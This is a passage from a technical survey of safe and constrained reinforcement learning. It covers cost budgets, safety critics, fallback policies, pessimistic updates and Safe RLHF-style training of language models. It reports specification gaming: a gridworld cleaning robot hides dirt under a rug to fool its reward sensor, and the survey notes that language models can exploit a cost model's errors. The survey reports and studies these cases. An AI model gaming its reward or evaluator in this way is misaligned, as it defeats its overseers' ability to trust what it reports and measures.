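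The experiments covered five simulated tasks with four seeds each. A point robot and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without letting it leave a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. CSC reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning.

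Even with an allowed failure rate of zero, the robots failed quite often early on, because the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The walking task also used prior knowledge, since every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

### Starting with a small budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, observed that agents with smaller budgets usually had smaller bursts of cost early in training. They suggest that a policy quickly learns extremely unsafe actions if the budget is large enough to permit them. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts with a small budget and gradually increases it. In Safety Gym, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. *Safety Modulation* instead starts with a loose limit and tightens it, to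 prevent early caution.

Simmer also gives the policy its remaining budget as an input. Suppose two safe paths to a goal cross, and one uses most of the budget before the crossing. Without this input, the policy can't distinguish the two paths at the crossing, so a robot that took that path may continue along the costlier half of the other one and exceed the budget.

A fixed schedule cannot respond to violations, so Sootla and colleagues built two versions that adjust the budget during training. PI Simmer uses a proportional-integral controller to raise the budget when cost is below the scheduled level and lower it when cost is above. Q Simmer learns when to move the budget one step up or down. After a clear violation, it earns 2 points for lowering the budget and loses 1 for leaving it unchanged or raising it.

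Both versions of Simmer were tested on a pendulum that must swing upright, with a cost limit on every episode rather than on the average across episodes. Both reduced the number of episodes over the limit, apart from an initial burst of violations. PI Simmer did better, but it needed a schedule chosen in advance.

With a limit on average cost, the remaining-budget input removed almost all violations in the pendulum task, even without a schedule. In six Safety Gym tasks, adding both the input and a simple schedule to PID Lagrangian left returns about the same and generally lowered costs and cost rates.

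A lower cost rate does not necessarily mean a smaller overshoot. For example, an agent that spends equal parts of training at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 and meets each one exactly has a cost rate of 0.0175. An agent that exactly meets a budget of 25 throughout has a higher rate, 0.025, even though neither agent overshoots.

Sootla and colleagues assume that the agent can do the task at every budget in the schedule. This assumption may fail if the first budget is very small, as with the simulated hand that stopped moving under CPO. They also acknowledge that Simmer needs more experience, because it in effect learns a series of policies. The initial burst gets smaller but does not disappear, and they see no way to remove it without assuming more about the environment.

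### Handing over to a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026) assumes that a safe policy is available before training begins. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with this prior policy, which earns little reward and can come from a simulator or recorded data. A second policy, which is still learning, controls the robot as long as the prior could take over without exceeding the cost budget.

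SOOPER learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, including how uncertain each prediction is. At every step of a real episode it does the following:

1. The learning policy proposes an action.
2. A critic estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It adds a surcharge wherever the model is uncertain.
3. SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode.
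4. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose that the budget is 25 and the robot has incurred a cost of 14. The critic expects a further cost of 7 and adds a surcharge of 3, so the total is 24 and the learning policy keeps control. Some steps later, the cost so far is 17, the expected further cost is 6 and the surcharge is still 3. The total is 26, so the prior takes over. (The algorithm also discounts later costs, which this example ignores.)

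The check has to include the proposed action because the prior can take over only after that action. If the total was below 25 before the last permitted action, the expected cost of handing over to the prior afterwards is still within budget.

The learning policy trains on imagined episodes that the model generates, so it can try dangerous behaviour without moving the robot. An imagined episode ends when the prior would take over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would collect from there. If the prior would collect 5 and a safe alternative 9, the policy learns to avoid triggering the handover. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages exploration. This design turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so SOOPER needs no Lagrange multiplier.

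The paper proves that, with high probability, expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It also proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so average performance approaches the optimum. Some earlier methods with safety guarantees first explored without regard to reward, and their theory allowed arbitrarily poor performance until that phase ended.

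Both results depend on strong assumptions. The environment must respond smoothly to actions, with known limits on how sharply its response can change, and the model's uncertainty bounds must contain the environment's true behavior. The prior must be at least as safe as the best feasible policy from every state, including states it would never reach on its own. A prior that drives slowly and keeps far from obstacles may not act safely if it takes over at high speed beside one.

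The working version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which may not satisfy the theorem's condition. The experiments therefore matter as much as the proof:

- In five simulated tasks, the prior came from a simulator with altered physics. The largest cost that SOOPER recorded during training stayed within the limit in every task. It earned at least about as much as any other method that also met the limit.
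- In PointGoal1, the prior came from 2 million recorded steps. SOOPER stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods.
- In a task with camera images, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart without leaving a permitted range. SOOPER met the limit and came close to optimal performance.
- On a real remote-controlled race car, the agent had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER met the limit throughout training in all five runs and finished with about twice the prior's reward.

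The comparison methods were CRPO, SAILR and a primal-dual method. Like SOOPER, SAILR hands over to a backup policy. All the methods started from the same prior, so the prior alone does not explain SOOPER's advantage.

### Pessimistic policy updates

Designers can also build pessimism into the policy update. *SHAPO*, from June 2026, changes only this update, so they can add it to most algorithms that learn from the current policy's experience.

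An ordinary update calculates which change to the network's parameters would most improve the current policy. SHAPO first moves the parameters slightly in a direction that worsens the policy, calculates the improvement from there, and applies it to the original policy. If a small change in the parameters makes the policy much worse, the agent probably has little experience of the situations involved, so SHAPO treats this sensitivity as a sign of uncertainty.

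The paper derives the effect for a policy that samples its actions from a normal distribution. The table applies the paper's formula to one action at a time, with the shift size δ set to 0.005, as in the paper's example.

| Action | Better or worse than average | Change in its influence on the update |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation from the mean | Worse | −1% |
| One standard deviation from the mean | Better | −1% |
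| Three standard deviations from the mean | Worse | +30% |
| Three standard deviations from the mean | Better | −24% |

SHAPO learns more from rare bad actions and less from rare good ones. At δ = 0.0001, the most common setting in the experiments, the two larger changes are only about 4%. "Bad" covers reward and cost combined, so a harmless action that earns little can also count as bad.

The experiments added SHAPO to CPO, CRPO, a PID Lagrangian method and SauteRL, the method behind PPOSauté. Two tasks came from Safety Gym and used a budget of 10, with training lasting 10 million steps. In the other two, Ant and Walker2d, a robot had to run without falling, and safety was measured by the total number of falls in 5 million steps. SauteRL was tested only on the Safety Gym tasks. With five seeds per setting, SHAPO improved safety, reward or both on every task. In PointGoal1, SauteRL already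 had the lowest cost rate, and SHAPO reduced it further without lowering the return.

SHAPO also made high-cost episodes rarer. In Ant, it lowered the 95th percentile of episode cost, the level that only the worst 5% of episodes exceed. In Walker2d, it lowered the 80th percentile, but the 95th stayed near one, so roughly 5% or more of episodes still included a fall.

The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the average reduction in cost is hard to state precisely. When adding SHAPO to each baseline, the experimenters tuned SHAPO's settings but kept the baseline's fixed, which favours SHAPO somewhat. SHAPO adds a modest amount of computation. Training PID Lagrangian on PointGoal1 took 100 minutes with SHAPO and 85 without.

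SHAPO does little about the first violations because, with a fixed δ, its pessimism starts low and grows with experience. Under the paper's formula with δ = 0.0001, the update after 1,000 steps treats the policy as if its true performance were at the 33rd percentile of the plausible range, and after 10,000 steps, at the 8th. The formula uses the raw number of steps, but consecutive steps are too similar to count as independent evidence, so real pessimism probably grows more slowly. The paper's reason for low pessimism at the start is to avoid suppressing exploration. An alternative schedule that keeps the percentile fixed also outperformed the ordinary algorithm.

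### Easier levels first

A designer can also train an agent on an easier version of the task first, as in the HASARD experiments where this raised rewards on Level 3. Some PPO-PID agents trained for 100 million steps on each level, and others for 300 million steps on Level 3 alone. The table shows their final scores on Level 3, where the budget is 5.

| Training | Remedy Rush reward | Remedy Rush cost | Collateral Damage reward | Collateral Damage cost |
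|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 only | 6.7 | 3.9 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 18.8 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 5.2 |

Tomilin and colleagues found in CRAX that training on easier levels first, or transferring an agent that had already learned to be safe, helped on some of the hardest tasks but not all of them. The agents that started on easier levels outperformed the PPO-PID agents in the main benchmark, which trained only on Level 3 for 500 million steps. In Remedy Rush, they also used almost all of the cost budget, which suggests that the agents trained only on Level 3 were too cautious.

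HASARD compares final rewards and costs, so these results do not show whether the agents committed fewer violations during training. They probably still went through a risk-taking stage. The PPO-PID agent in the four-stage account did so within 100 million steps on Level 1 of Remedy Rush, and the first part of this curriculum is just as long. Easier levels may therefore move the risk-taking to where it does less damage. That would help a designer who can make the easy level safe, for example with soft obstacles or a slower robot.

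### Comparing the routes

| Route | Knowledge needed in advance | Violations during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE+ | A safe baseline policy and its cost | No policy over budget, with high probability | Approaches the best feasible return |
| Safety critic | None, except a standing controller for the walking robot | Up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods | Similar or higher |
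| Simmer | Budgets at which the agent can do the task | Smaller initial burst and generally lower cost rate | Similar to PID Lagrangian |
| SOOPER | A prior policy that can take over safely | Average cost within the limit in all reported tests | At least about as high as other methods that met the limit |
| SHAPO | None | Usually lower total cost and fewer high-cost episodes | Usually similar or higher |
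| Easier levels first | Easier versions of the task | HASARD reports only final costs | Higher on some of the hardest levels |

Only DOPE+ and SOOPER come with a proof that every policy stays within the budget, and both begin with a policy that already does. DOPE+ is limited to small problems, so SOOPER is the stronger option for a robot if a suitable prior policy exists. Without one, a designer can use a safety critic, Simmer or SHAPO to reduce violations, but should expect some violations at the start. These three methods change different parts of training (the action, the budget and the update), so a designer could in principle combine them.

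No experiment compares all the methods for avoiding the risk-taking stage. SHAPO and SOOPER both used PointGoal1, but SHAPO's agents started from random behaviour and SOOPER's from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps. Comparing their violations directly would mostly measure the effect of that head start.

### Do violations in simulation matter?

One objection to methods that avoid violations during training is that a simulated robot can drive through a hazard without hurting anyone. If a designer trains a policy entirely in simulation and then stops the learning, only the final policy can do harm. Such methods may then waste time, or reduce the final return by limiting what the agent can discover.

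The objection is sound if the simulator is accurate enough, but real machines often behave differently from their simulations. The race car received 60 commands per second, with delays in both its motors and the system that tracked its position. The policy from the simulator was safe on the real car but earned about half the reward that SOOPER earned after further training on the car. To gain the rest, the car had to learn in the real world, where hitting an obstacle could damage it. A simulator can also make a policy look safer than it is, so the real machine may exceed the budget before further learning begins.

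Simulated violations also matter when an experiment stands in for learning on a real machine. If the experiment is meant to predict how many times a robot would fall while learning to walk, the number of simulated falls is the result, even though no robot was damaged.

As the objection recommends, SOOPER's learning policy takes risks in simulated episodes while the real robot stays within its budget. But obtaining its prior may also involve risk. The PointGoal1 experiment counts costs only after learning from recorded data has finished. The 2 million recorded steps amount to 2,000 full episodes. If a real robot had collected them, any accidents during collection would belong in the total.

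## Does meeting the budget make an agent safe?

A policy that stays within its cost budget can still have very bad episodes, and the cost signal may leave out some of the harm the designer cares about. Most of the evidence comes from small policies in simulated tasks, so it may not apply to agents built on large pretrained models.

### What an average allows

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives landing a plane as a case where a limit on average cost isn't enough, since a 99% chance of landing safely may be too low. The paper also tests CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on a double pendulum that had to stay balanced but incurred cost at certain angles. Both methods met the limit on average, but they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and costs varied widely between episodes.

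Sauté, the method behind PPOSauté, applies the budget to every episode. It changes the environment instead of the learning algorithm:

1. At the start of an episode, the remaining budget z is 1.
2. After each step, the program subtracts that step's cost, divided by d, from z. The policy receives z as an extra input.
3. The agent earns its ordinary reward while z is zero or higher. Once z falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the reward for every remaining step.

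With a budget of 25, a robot that has spent 10 steps in hazards has z = 0.6. The 26th unsafe step lowers z to −0.04, and the robot receives only penalties for the rest of the episode.

Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the optimal policy stays within budget in every episode with probability one. But training needs a finite penalty. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 made high-cost episodes rarer, but some returned at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000, probably because penalties that large disrupt learning. Without z among the policy's inputs, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task.

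Sauté was also tested on a simplified Car Goal task, with a random starting position and a fixed hazard near the goal. The budget was about 20, the average cost of ordinary TRPO. The figures come from training data.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90% of episodes cost at most | 99% of episodes cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
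| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR constraint | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID had the lowest mean cost of the three methods that limit the average, but its worst 1% of episodes each had a cost of at least 83, four times the budget. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning, though they credit PID with steadier training. The lack of a difference is weak evidence against PID, because ordinary TRPO's average cost was already close to the budget and a multiplier had almost nothing to correct.

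Sauté earned about 5% less reward than ordinary TRPO and incurred no cost in at least 99% of episodes. But its mean cost was 0.22, so the other episodes, at most 1% of the total, must have had an average cost of at least 22, which means some of them exceeded the budget.

The proof covers the optimal policy, which training may not find. In CRAX, PPOSauté kept even its average cost within the budget in only a quarter of the settings. Sootla and colleagues also acknowledge that Sauté does not address violations during training.

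### A limit on every action

An agent can respect its budget over a whole episode and still take one disastrous action. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action:

limit = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × caution factor

The caution factor is at most 1 and gets smaller in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the estimated cost of the policy's chosen action exceeds the limit, a filter substitutes a safer action.

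Suppose the budget is 10, the episode has 100 steps and the caution factor is 1. The first action may incur a cost of up to 0.1. If the car has used only 2 units after 50 steps, the limit rises to 8 / 50 = 0.16. Total cost can't exceed the budget, because each action uses at most an equal share of what is left. For the same reason, the remaining budget per step can fall only if an action exceeds its cost limit. While every action complies, only the caution factor can tighten the filter, although Tomashevskiy describes it as tightening as cost accumulates.

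The rule suits costs that vary by degree, such as closeness to other cars, which Tomashevskiy used. It would work oddly in Safety Gym, where a step costs either 0 or 1. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the limit would start at 0.025 per step, which would forbid every unsafe step. A robot that complied would reach the last 25 steps with its whole budget left, and the rule would then allow all of them to be unsafe.

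Tomashevskiy added the filter to a trained driving policy and tested it on merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack, each under four traffic conditions. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The main comparison was with the same policy without a filter, so it does not show how much the budget rule improves on a simpler filter with a fixed limit.

The guarantee depends on an accurate cost estimate and on a fallback action whose cost is within the limit. A car with vehicles close on every side may have no such action.

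### When the cost leaves something out

Even an agent that incurs no cost may do harm that the cost signal doesn't measure. In level 1 of Safety Gym's Goal task, for example, a robot can knock the vase around without incurring any cost.

Ray and colleagues respond to a general form of this criticism. Critics argue that constraints move the problem of specifying what people want without solving it, because a designer who can write a faulty reward function can also write a faulty cost function.

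Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, when a robot switches to assembling a different product, its old reward may be useless, but the rule against hitting people still applies. They present this as a plausible argument and don't test it experimentally.

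### The robot that covered the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a small example of a faulty reward. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells and a bin in one. It can vacuum up a piece of dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts a cell as clean if it is empty or covered.

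Two hand-written policies, tested on 20 layouts, show the fault. One covered all the dirt and delivered none of it, with an average sensor score of 24.0. The other took dirt to the bin, delivering an average of 3.6 of the four pieces, and scored 23.9.

Osei then trained one agent on the sensor reward alone and another on the sensor reward minus twice a cost. The cost was 1 for each piece of dirt covered, plus 1 if the robot ended the episode still carrying dirt.

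| | Sensor reward only | With cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |

The cost works because it exactly matches the fault in the reward. In every episode:

rise in sensor score = pieces delivered + cost

Osei reports 3 = 2 + 1 for the second agent. The final 1 is a piece of dirt that the robot never delivered and still had at the end, so the penalty eliminated covering but not the other way of gaming the sensor.

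The second agent's total reward, apart from some extra reward for moving in the right direction, was the rise in sensor score minus twice the cost. This equals pieces delivered minus cost, so the penalty put the true goal back into the reward. Osei had to know both loopholes to do this, and a designer who knew them could simply have corrected the reward. If the robot could also block the sensor, its score could rise with no delivery and no cost, and even a budget of zero would not prevent this.

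The formula also guarantees that if a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K in every episode, the robot delivers at least the rise in sensor score minus K. Osei did not test such a limit, and the guarantee holds only if the list of loopholes is complete.

The second agent also trained on 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards the first agent's because it didn't learn how to do the job from the penalty alone.

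On this evidence, the critics have the stronger case. The constraint corrected errors that the designer already knew about. The experiment doesn't test whether prohibitions are easier to learn or transfer, because Osei wrote the cost by hand and trained the agents on a single layout. Yao (2025) presents a framework closer to Ray and colleagues' proposal. It derives a language model's constraints from good and bad demonstrations, and these constraints are meant to carry over to new domains.

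### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains one with a Lagrange multiplier, using imagined video in place of risky trials:

1. Starting from one image, the policy proposes 16 sequences of movements.
2. A video model predicts what the camera would show during each sequence.
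3. One network scores progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.
4. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities.
5. The multiplier changes by 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2), where 0.2 is the budget.
6. The policy update compares the 16 sequences with one another and favours those with a better balance of reward and cost.

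In the simulated tests, obstacles were either near a robot arm's target object (Level I) or further away along the arm's path (Level II). The safety training used only Level I. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm completed its task, then the percentage in which it did so without a collision.

| Method | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.12 / 39.00 | 52.12 / 43.38 |
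| WMPO (imagined video, no safety cost) | 60.62 / 44.88 | 55.75 / 46.12 |
| SafeVLA (safety constraint, no imagined video) | 54.25 / 45.00 | 56.50 / 49.50 |
| SafeDojo | 64.50 / 53.25 | 57.00 / 49.62 |

SafeDojo led SafeVLA in safe success by 8.25 percentage points on Level I but by almost nothing on Level II. On Level II, both constrained methods still did better than the unconstrained ones. This modestly supports the idea that prohibitions transfer, although only the obstacles moved and the kinds of task stayed the same.

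SafeDojo's predicted cost was 0.101, well under its budget of 0.2. But in a tuning test on one task, the robot arm completed 74% of trials with the chosen setting and only 58% without a collision, so in 16% of trials it hit something and still finished. The budget applies to a network's predictions about imagined video, and by the paper's own account, meeting it does not establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint.

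The multiplier also had little time to adjust. Training made only 20 to 100 policy updates, and a cost 0.2 above the budget moves the multiplier by 0.01 per update. The results therefore depended heavily on its starting value. Safe success on the same task was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The designer had to search for a good starting value, much as with a fixed penalty.

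SafeDojo completed 76% of trials across five tasks on a real robot, and it completed 70% without a collision. These were the best averages of the methods tested, but the number of trials was small.

### Language models with a cost limit

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

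Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the harmlessness data to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero. They then used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on cost. They wanted the limit to hold for every response, but that was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful. Seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100, gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adaptive multiplier.

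The cost was only an estimate of harm. On test data, the cost model classified 96% of responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety about two-thirds of the time, so even a cost model that matched their labels perfectly would have reproduced much of their disagreement.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Averaging costs is riskier for language models than in Safety Gym because a response's cost can be strongly negative, so one very safe answer can offset a seriously harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". For example, if two responses have costs of −10 and 5, their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. In Safety Gym, a robot's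 cost cannot go below zero, so under a limit of 25, a harmless episode can offset at most 25 units of excess cost in other episodes.

RePO, a method from Peng and colleagues, replaces each cost C with max(0, C), so safe responses cannot offset the cost of unsafe ones. It optimises safe responses only for helpfulness and penalises unsafe ones with a weight that never decreases. Peng and colleagues compared it with Safe RLHF on two small models.

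| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

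With Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B's average cost was far below the limit of zero, but the cost model still rated more than 9% of its responses unsafe. GPT-4 rated almost half unsafe, but on a largely different set of prompts, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. GPT-4's ratings are still a useful check because RePO's training signal came from the same cost model, and a language model can learn to exploit a cost model's errors. RePO scored better than Safe RLHF on both safety ratings and on helpfulness.

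### Successors to Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. The paper replaces the ordinary constraint on expected cost with one that must hold with high confidence.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) deals with oscillation by adding optimistic steps to both the policy and multiplier updates, as Ding and colleagues did for smaller problems.

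Two other methods control the language model's responses during generation without changing its parameters. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends Sauté by tracking the remaining safety budget during each response and using a critic to guide the choice of text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation.

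The amount of reward given up for safety may also differ between robots and language models. The table shows how often judges in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) preferred a trained model to the model it started from.

| Training | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on helpfulness only | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| PbCRL, the paper's method | 80.7% | 82.1% |

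Training for helpfulness alone also made the model more harmless, and adding a cost improved both scores. In Safety Gym, by contrast, PPO-Lagrangian's return was about three-quarters lower than PPO's. The paper attributes the difference to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in language tasks. That correlation depends on the prompts. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the more helpful answer is the more harmful one. A developer therefore can't use return-cost frontiers from simulated robots to predict how much helpfulness a language model would lose under a tighter limit.
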